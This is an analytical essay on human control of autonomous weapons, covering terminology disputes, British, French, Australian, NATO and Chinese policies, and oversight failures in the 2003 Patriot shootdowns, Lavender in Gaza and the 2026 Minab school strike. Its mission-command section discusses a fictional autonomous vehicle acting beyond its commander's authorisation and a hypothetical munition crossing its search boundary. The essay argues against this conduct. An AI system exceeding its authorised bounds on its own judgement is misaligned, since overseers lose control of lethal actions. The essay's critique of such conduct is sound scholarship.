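The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a proposal to replace "meaningful" with "mindful", to emphasise deliberate and conscious judgement. The new word describes well what the hurried analyst lacks, but a requirement for mindful control would be no easier to enforce, because an inspector cannot observe how consciously someone made a decision.

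One reply is that the law of war already depends on vague standards. Article 36 noted that nobody can specify the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, yet armed forces still apply the rule of proportionality. But courts and military lawyers have argued over that rule for decades, and they have no comparable body of cases on meaningful control.

Specific requirements would be better than the phrase "meaningful human control". JNSLP, an American national security law journal, introduces an article in which Major Matthew Miller tries to define meaningful control through command responsibility. The limits recommended by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) are easier to check. For example, an inspector could read a munition's maximum search time from its settings, although the ICRC does not specify how many hours or square kilometres are too many.

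The choice between "meaningful" and "appropriate" may matter less than the dispute suggests. "Appropriate" is the Pentagon's word, but the campaign group Article 36 listed "appropriate" human judgement among the terms for the same or a similar idea, in a briefing that Horowitz and Scharre quote. The Geneva experts have since turned to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some American lawyers, including DiNapoli in *The End of the Loop* (2026), also want the Pentagon to adopt the campaigners' standard.

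### Control spread across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong person. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she describes an F-16 pilot bombing a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range of the compound, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the legality of the strike, and probably never sees the compound.

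If meaningful control requires the operator to assess the target, this routine attack by a crewed aircraft does not meet that standard. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, and that the useful question is whether the organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. She warns that rules based on a misunderstanding of how targeting works could weaken existing law.

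Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* answers that human input in the earlier phases cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. It suggests that armed forces may have to design autonomous systems to work at human speed. This is too strict as a general rule, because it would seem to rule out what Ekelhof's pilot does, and a ship's gun limited to human speed would be useless against missiles.

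A narrower reply works better. In the F-16 mission, people chose that particular compound, and the pilot could rely on their work. When a munition searches for any vehicle of a certain type, nobody in the organisation has chosen the vehicle it finds, and spreading control among more people does not change that. Nor does spreading control help in the analyst's case if each person in the chain assumes that someone else has checked the software's list. Ekelhof's objection does count against definitions that cover only the operator, but Article 36's original version also required information for "others responsible for attack planning".

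### Trading control for accuracy

American officials also have a more basic objection, which is that what matters most is whether a weapon does what its user intends, and a user can sometimes achieve this better by giving up some control. For example, an F-16 pilot who drops an unguided bomb controls the aim, but wind and error may carry the bomb into the house next to the target compound. The pilot is more likely to hit the compound with a guided bomb, which a computer steers. A rule that required control for its own sake would favour the unguided bomb even though it is less accurate.

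The ICRC replies that guidance and target selection are different functions, so armed forces can use new technology to strike a chosen target more precisely without letting the weapon choose it. In the ICRC's view, autonomous selection makes attacks less precise, because the user approves only a general description of the target. The ICRC also argues for comparing people who choose their targets with people who let the weapon choose, instead of the usual comparison of humans with machines, because people are using a weapon in either case.

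Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how well a target profile can express what the commander wants. "Destroy anything flying at this ship at missile speed" captures a crew's intention closely. But no description of a lorry's shape can express a commander's wish to spare the lorries carrying refugees. In that case, giving up control also makes the weapon less likely to do what the commander wants.

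### From control to command

Some researchers would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", a term Devitt (2023) introduced in *Meaningful Human Command* by analogy with medicine. Patients can sign an advance care directive stating which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" for systems that no one can supervise because they act too fast or are out of contact for too long.

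The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down the fast events and speeding up the slow ones. In one of Devitt's examples, a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship would follow its orders within the directive's parameters and supply a record of its actions once it regained contact. Devitt argues that a force that considers a use of autonomous weapons justified should have to set out the justification in this way, though she does not endorse any particular use.

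In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same term for a looser form of control. They start from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent in a form it could process and act independently within it. It could also divide the mission and delegate parts to other machines. In their view, constant supervision gives the enemy a radio link to attack, slows decisions down and defeats the purpose of having autonomous systems.

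They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must send the commander a recommendation. Dust forces it to slow down, but this adds only 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, which does not get through, and then takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

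Most people would want a human driver to do the same. But suppose the machine is a munition searching for a missile launcher, and the launcher leaves the search area while the link is down. By the same reasoning, the munition could cross the boundary and attack, because the commander intended to destroy the launcher. The ICRC's definition of control forbids this, because the limit on area must hold even when nobody can be reached. Horowitz and Scharre's account also forbids it, unless the commander already knew enough about the ground beyond the boundary. The Pentagon's directive would not allow it either. A commander can approve a detour while it is under way but must approve a strike before it happens.

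Hepworth and colleagues want machines to stay within certified bounds, and they insist that human commanders keep their authority and responsibility. But in the fictional mission they describe, the vehicle succeeds by going beyond what the commander had authorised, which shows how hard it is to combine these limits with initiative. The story is also weak evidence that machines can handle such freedom, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote it themselves. A 2020 assessment gave mixed answers on whether machines could follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three answers to yes, partly on the basis of their story.

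Mission command works among soldiers partly because a lieutenant who departs from an order can explain the decision and face punishment for a bad one. If a machine departed from an order, the blame would have to fall on a commander who never approved the departure. Devitt's version largely avoids this problem because the commander authorises the permitted actions in advance, but the torpedo in her example could take a detour only if somebody had foreseen the need for one.

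## How Britain, France, Australia, NATO and China word the requirement

Britain, France, Australia, NATO and China all want people to stay responsible for what autonomous weapons do. They word this requirement differently, and all leave those who buy and use the weapons to decide much of what it means.

### Britain: "context-appropriate human involvement"

The current British rule comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry also dropped its narrow 2011 definition of autonomy. Campaigners at UNA-UK welcomed this because the old definition had kept attention on machines that might never exist.

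In the 2022 policy, the ministry explained that "involvement" can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. It gave the example of a warship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react. So the policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

The British policy gives much less guidance on cases other than the warship. UNA-UK objected that the phrase "could mean almost anything", and the campaign group Drone Wars, in *Killing By Code*, called the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The policy does not mention limits on how long or how widely a weapon may search, or whether users must understand what will trigger the weapon. It also leaves open whether a machine may identify people and fire on them automatically.

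In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked what guidance officers would get on the phrase. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, replied that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into practice, which would include elaborating on the phrase. She added that serving military lawyers carry out Britain's weapons reviews, and that their conclusions inform the instructions for using each system.

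Ministers often add a promise, as James Cartlidge did in 2023 when he told the Commons that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them", Forces News reported. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes a 2024 submission to the United Nations in which the government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". The promise is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it does not cover a weapon as long as somebody answers for it and the ministry considers the human involvement appropriate.

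A House of Lords committee examined British policy in 2023, and Cartlidge appeared before it that September with a senior general and a senior civil servant (AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). In its final report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The government declined to adopt a definition. According to Computer Weekly, it argued that caution was already built into its whole approach. Without a definition, Parliament cannot independently tell which weapons the policy covers.

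Joint Service Publication 936, a directive issued in November 2024, gives more detailed instructions. The Cove gives its key phrase as "appropriate human oversight". The directive makes named officials, called Responsible AI Senior Officers, answerable for how their parts of the ministry apply the policy. Project teams must assess the ethical risk of what they are building, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive therefore sets out who is supposed to do what, which the 2022 policy had not settled, but it does not specify how much oversight a particular weapon needs.

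### What changed in Britain in 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), which opened on 20 February, deals mainly with the safety and operating rules that companies and the forces must follow when they develop, test, manufacture and deploy these systems. The ministry wanted a regulatory environment "as permissive and simple as possible", and asked for examples of rules that take too much time or money. None of the review's six questions was about when a person should approve a strike. In July the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry wanted to "ease the burden on industry", according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*.

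The second development did concern human approval. In late May, after a drone industry summit in Latvia, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop. But he said Britain also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He insisted that this was consistent with government policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already identify and strike targets after launch.

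Carns was right about the wording. The 2022 policy never required people to always choose the targets, although the Financial Times described ministers as re-examining that principle. International lawyers told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from these decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that removing them could still put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility and the protection of civilians.

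Carns gave a new reason, that an enemy will have no scruples. In 2022 the ministry had argued that a ship's crew might have no time to approve a shot. Carns's argument applies equally to an attack that British commanders have plenty of time to plan.

According to the same newspaper report, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility on 7 May hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones, which then locked on to the wrong site by themselves. If so, the drones attacked a site in a friendly country because it resembled the specific target people had chosen.

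In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the government committed over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, including £220 million for up to 24 armed autonomous drones that will operate alongside Apache helicopters. A new AI taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces and has "permissions and operating freedoms" meant to let it deliver as fast as the technology develops.

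In one sentence, the plan also promises "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use. These could explain the 2022 phrase or replace it, but the sentence doesn't indicate whether they will do either.

The plan sets aside another £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, which will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write Britain's 2025 defence review, described the network to a parliamentary committee in July. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes him as saying that AI would manage its data, "supervised by clever people".

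Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer. In August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue that the new government should match these investments with mandatory testing and openness about how the forces use AI. They also report worries in Westminster about relying on American technology that someone else could switch off.

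When an MP asked in October how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office spoke of "safe, legal and ethical" development and listed its work at the United Nations and with NATO. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), does not mention human involvement. The MP had not asked about it, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

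### France: full and partial autonomy

France's position rests largely on an April 2021 opinion from its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister. The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partially autonomous ones.

The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, exceed the limits people have set for it, and decide to act when no human command has assessed the situation. It considered such weapons unacceptable on ethical, legal and military grounds. Even so, it wanted France to keep researching autonomy, partly so that French forces could defend themselves if an enemy used fully autonomous weapons.

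A commander using a partially autonomous weapon first assesses the situation and can then let the machine carry out critical tasks, including identifying and engaging targets, within set limits of time and area. The commander remains responsible throughout.

The French committee's category of "partially autonomous" weapons is broad. The Pentagon would class a munition that searches an area for one model of armoured vehicle as autonomous, but the same munition could count as partially autonomous under the committee's definitions if the commander has assessed the area and the munition cannot rewrite its instructions. France can therefore reject "fully autonomous" weapons and still buy many of the weapons that worry campaigners.

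The French opinion is more specific than the British phrase about what a person must do, since someone in command has to assess the situation before handing over the task. It leaves open how long that assessment remains valid. The opinion is advisory, so it binds the armed forces only as far as ministers and commanders turn it into orders.

### Australia: principles without procedures

Australia's Department of Defence published its policy on the responsible use of AI in March 2026. According to The Cove, it has three requirements:

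- lawfulness, including a weapons review under Article 36;
- adherence to "values-based principles";
- "proportionate controls".

The article on The Cove supports the policy but argues that the doctrine needed to apply it is missing. In its example, a commander with ninety seconds to decide on an ally's recommendation asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The author finds no published Australian doctrine that answers the question. The Australian manuals on targeting and the law of armed conflict are the natural places for an answer, but neither sets out what a commander should do when an ally's software has produced the recommendation. Until doctrine covers this case, each commander has to invent a procedure on the spot.

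The author suggests several procedures that units could try in the meantime. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander must acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. In another, a second officer has to agree if the expected civilian harm is above a set level or if the recommendation comes from an ally. The legal officer would also ask five prepared questions, starting with whether the evidence shows, without relying on the AI, that the target is lawful.

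These suggestions are more specific than the official phrases, and an inspector could check whether a unit had followed them. Following them would also use up part of the ninety seconds. Whether the target is lawful "independent of the AI" is the right question, but a commander who has only the ally's model and intelligence may have no independent evidence.

The article is one author's view, published on a site for professional debate, and internal manuals may contain more than the public ones. But the author writes as someone who has been present when such decisions were made and still has unanswered questions. The author ends by reminding fellow officers that they can say no.

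### NATO: a promise between allies

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021, as part of its first AI strategy, and revised the strategy in July 2024. The principle closest to the American rule calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and states that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Another requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

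The American directive is about the use of force. NATO's principles apply to all military AI, including software that schedules lorry repairs, so they do not specify who must approve an attack. In NATO's phrase, "human" describes the responsibility, not the judgement. A country could comply by naming an officer who answers for a weapon's attacks without giving that officer any part in them.

NATO's members made a political commitment to follow the principles when they develop and use AI, but they did not sign a treaty. NATO cannot inspect members' weapons or punish those that ignore the principles. Its Data and AI Review Board helps members put the principles into practice. Most of the alliance's weapons belong to its members, so the principles directly govern only what NATO itself buys, such as the version of Maven it acquired in 2025.

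The principles probably matter most as a shared minimum. Members without a detailed policy of their own can adopt them, and officers from different countries can refer to them when planning together. The principles cannot settle disputes about whether a particular strike involved enough human judgement, because each government decides that for its own forces.

### China: human control and Party control

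China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. The closest document is a position paper on military AI that it presented to other governments in December 2021, in which it called on countries to keep AI-enabled weapons under human control. This wording is stronger than "appropriate judgment" or "involvement", and closer to what campaigners ask for. But China has not said publicly who in its armed forces must exercise this control, or at what point in an attack. It also objects only to autonomous weapons that meet its narrow definition.

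Chinese military writers are more open about their doubts. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for a 2024 study. The writers, many of them defence specialists, worried about the quality of the military's data, its ability to test AI systems properly, and the risk that an enemy could hack or deceive those systems. They doubted that commanders could trust systems with these weaknesses. Much of this would be familiar to American officers. These objections are mostly practical and would weaken as the technology improved.

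Chinese military writers also worry that autonomous systems could weaken the Communist Party's command of the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party, and its units have political commissars who share authority with the commanders. A weapon that chose its own targets would be harder for the Party to direct, especially in a crisis where one unplanned attack could start a war.

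This gives Beijing a reason to want human control that has nothing to do with protecting civilians. It may still restrain the use of autonomous weapons, but only where a weapon might not do what its leaders order. The Party would have no such reason to object to a weapon that reliably attacked whatever they wanted. The desire for political control might even make autonomy more attractive, since leaders who distrust junior officers could prefer a program they have approved in advance.

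### The rules compared

The table adds the United States for comparison. Some entries are inferences from the public documents, and secret rules could be stricter.

| | Must a person approve each attack? | Who judges whether people are involved enough? | Can officials set the rule aside? | Do they publish compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Senior Pentagon officials, for weapons that need review | Yes, the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases | No |
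| Britain | No | The ministry's own officials, officers and lawyers | Ministers can rewrite the policy | No, though the directive is public |
| France | No, if a commander has set the limits | The commander and the ministry | Yes, the committee only advises | No |
| Australia | Not among the three requirements | The department, and in practice the commander | The department can change its policy, but not the duty to review weapons | No |
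| NATO | No | Each member | Members face no legal penalty | No |
| China | Not stated | The Party's military leadership | No detailed public rule exists | No |

None of the six wordings clearly requires a person to approve each attack. Omitting that requirement is defensible for a ship's gun, but the same wording also covers weapons that search for targets on land. Only the American directive has a published list that treats some defensive weapons differently from other weapons.

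In every case, the organisation that wants the weapon also judges whether people have enough say over it. Armed forces have some reason to judge strictly, because commanders do not want weapons that hit their own troops, but they have less reason when the risks fall mainly on foreign civilians.

The American waiver, which looks like the biggest exception in the table, applies only if someone asks for it and a named official grants it. A British official who wants less human involvement may not need a waiver, because the official can conclude that the context calls for less. The American standard is just as flexible on this point, but the directive also requires tests and signatures that officials cannot skip without a decision to do so.

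Britain, France, Australia and China have all joined Additional Protocol I, which obliges them to review new weapons. Ministers cannot set this duty aside by changing a policy. The Protocol does not require governments to publish the results, so outsiders can read most of the rules but cannot find out whether any of these governments has ever rejected a weapon because it gave people too little control.

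The differences in wording may matter least when allies fight together. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in a coalition in practice follow whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. An Australian officer using an American system therefore relies on the Pentagon's view of how much judgement is appropriate, but still answers for the strike under Australian law.

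## How human oversight fails in practice

National rules on autonomy rely on a person who can notice a mistake and stop the attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile crew had the power to stop an attack but shot down a British aircraft. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly approved men as bombing targets after checking little more than their sex. In 2026, American staff approved a strike that hit an Iranian school.

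### Why a person's approval may add little

The best-known explanation for failures of human oversight is automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that people rely too much on a machine even when they have contradictory information. After software has been right 200 times in a row, checking it seems like wasted effort, and a busy operator will start to skim.

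Some people approve a bad target for reasons other than bias. They may have only ten seconds to decide, or a hundred more targets to review before morning. Sometimes the only information they can check comes from the same database that produced the recommendation, so even a very sceptical officer would approve it. Training can make people more suspicious, but they would still need an independent source to check the recommendation against.

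It also makes sense for a crew to go along with the machine when in doubt. They may die if they ignore a real missile, but if they follow the procedure and fire on a false alarm, they can expect investigators to put at least part of the blame on the procedure.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and fires interceptors at those classified as hostile. In 2003 its main job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire to defend themselves.

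The British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructs the first shooting. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, two Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, a Patriot computer compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

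The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment for answering had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the aircrew did not know about. The battery could send an encrypted query but had not loaded the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

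According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). FlightGlobal adds that the crew were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, and the missile killed the plane's pilot and navigator. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

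Later in the campaign, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crew shot it down, killing the pilot. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. Some crews had reason to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery, described in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) how the system showed incoming missiles that did not exist and marked American aircraft as missiles.

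US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This conclusion is probably fair to the crew, but it means the procedures themselves led to the shooting.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board first criticised the identification equipment when explaining the friendly fire, as this equipment had already performed badly in many exercises. It added that even very rare failures could be deadly with so many aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy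 missile.

If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew told that the software correctly identified 99.99 per cent of aircraft would trust its alarms far too much.

The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to consider each track, but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly planes. The Board also criticised the weak links between air-defence systems and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

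Hawley warns against putting too much of the blame on the operators. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach the training courses. The Army's own investigators criticised those courses for drilling crews in routines instead of training their judgement. Commanders also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Over 25 years, as engineers automated more of the system, the crew's job had changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, but the Army had carried on training crews as operators.

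Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI lie in how people use it, and calls it a myth that they lie in the technology. The Patriot shootings only partly support this. The crews trusted the software too much, but the software was also wrong, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no other information.

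### Lavender in Gaza

The officers in the Lavender case had more time than the Patriot crews, and the targets they approved were not about to attack them. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI targeting. They describe a program that learned the characteristics of known militants, such as how they communicated, and looked for the same characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target, and at the peak there were 37,000.

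About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its large-scale use. From then on, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had picked someone. For suspected junior militants, they checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from stamping approvals. Someone still had to assess the likely civilian harm, but two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

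The check could only reveal a mistake if the voice on the line was female. If a Hamas member had given his phone to his brother or son, the target still passed the check. An officer who listened for 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds might have done no better without other intelligence on whose voice it was.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were mistakes. The true number could have been higher. B. said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the threshold, which brought in police and civil defence workers, and that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. In addition, the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so some of the 90 per cent may not have been fighters.

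The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

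Both accounts of the checks could be true, because an army can require an independent examination that its officers skip under pressure. The accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool for finding "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that the army had used it in 2021 and that people make the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the army had no such software, though it does not show how officers used it after October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

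The individual figures are less certain than the general picture. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work, while several described the male-or-female check. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza, not all of them AI, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

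B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Supporters of autonomy make the same argument from human weakness, and it has some force. But the system's known error rate of one in ten was a reason to check its results, and by these accounts the army used that figure to justify no longer checking them.

### The school in Minab

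On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Bloomberg later counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (NPR, 2026).

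The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The United States had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. Investigators believed Central Command officers generated the coordinates from old data, according to New York Times reporting cited in TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*.

Journalists' sources differ on whether anyone could have known. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019 but nobody saw the note, partly because the military's systems did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN story in which three sources say that the platform used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which staff ignored for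 the sake of "expediency".

These accounts are compatible if the warnings mentioned only that the intelligence was old, and the note recorded what had changed. In that case the staff knew they ought to look again but not that the building was a school. Someone who approved the target without seeing the warnings or the note would have had no reason to object.

The role of AI is the most disputed part. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said that Maven helped identify top-priority targets in the campaign. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was working inside Maven. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets and that investigators were still examining whether any software was to blame. Sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, according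 to Erfan, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said the causes included over-reliance on AI, old satellite imagery and staff cuts.

No public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school as a target or misread an image of it. Its image recognition has been unreliable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that put its accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in bad conditions. But the error at Minab seems to have been in the records before any software ranked the targets. Software could still have made that error more dangerous. When staff build each strike package by hand, several people have to read the file, and one of them may ask how old the image is. A faster system can turn the same outdated entry into a strike with fewer people reading it. This explanation would fit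 both the sources who blame people and those who blame reliance on AI.

The Pentagon has published none of its findings. It opened a fuller inquiry in March, and the results reached Central Command in April, according to KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. On 19 May the head of the command said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff that the report, nearly finished for months, would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*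 (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

### How much time 1,000 targets leave

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single team handling 1,000 targets one after another in the first 24 hours of the war would have had about 86 seconds for each. With several teams working in parallel, the time for each target is:

time per target = number of teams × time available ÷ number of targets

The pace later slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day. The table is based on the assumption that the teams work round the clock and share the targets equally.

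| Teams on duty at once | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 5,500 targets in 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 5 hours 14 minutes |

The 86 seconds is not an estimate of how long anyone looked at a target, because teams can work in parallel and the Pentagon has not disclosed how many it had. Parallel teams allow more time only for the steps that are divided among them. If fifty teams prepare targets but the same commander must sign off on every strike, that commander still has only 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

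The calculation also leaves out work done before the war. Officials had been developing possible Iranian targets for years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. In four weeks, one team working round the clock would have had about 40 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The school was a fixed building, and the military's files had described it wrongly for years. Haste may explain why nobody caught the error on the day, but it doesn't explain why the files hadn't been corrected earlier.

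### An experiment in nine countries

Investigators can rarely tell whether an operator would have decided differently without the machine's advice, but researchers can test this in experiments by varying the advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance, then gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. Some got help from a human and others from an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they said the helper was.

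People's knowledge of AI affected how much they relied on it. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their competence. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the helper was said to be.

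If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make matters worse by taking recruits from distrust to overconfidence. That is far from certain, because the sample represented the general public, and nobody in it faced a missile or a superior demanding more targets. The study is better evidence about how automation bias depends on background knowledge than about how often that bias causes wrongful attacks.

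### Remedies and what they cost in speed

Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better procedures. The Army tried all three on Patriot, with discouraging results. From late 2005 it prepared a unit to test new software and a new battalion-level control centre, which would take over firing decisions from what one critic called "two people inside a van". The unit completed its training events, but its crews did not reach the required standard. Hawley reports that during the test, friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that cause them were "still all-too-frequent".

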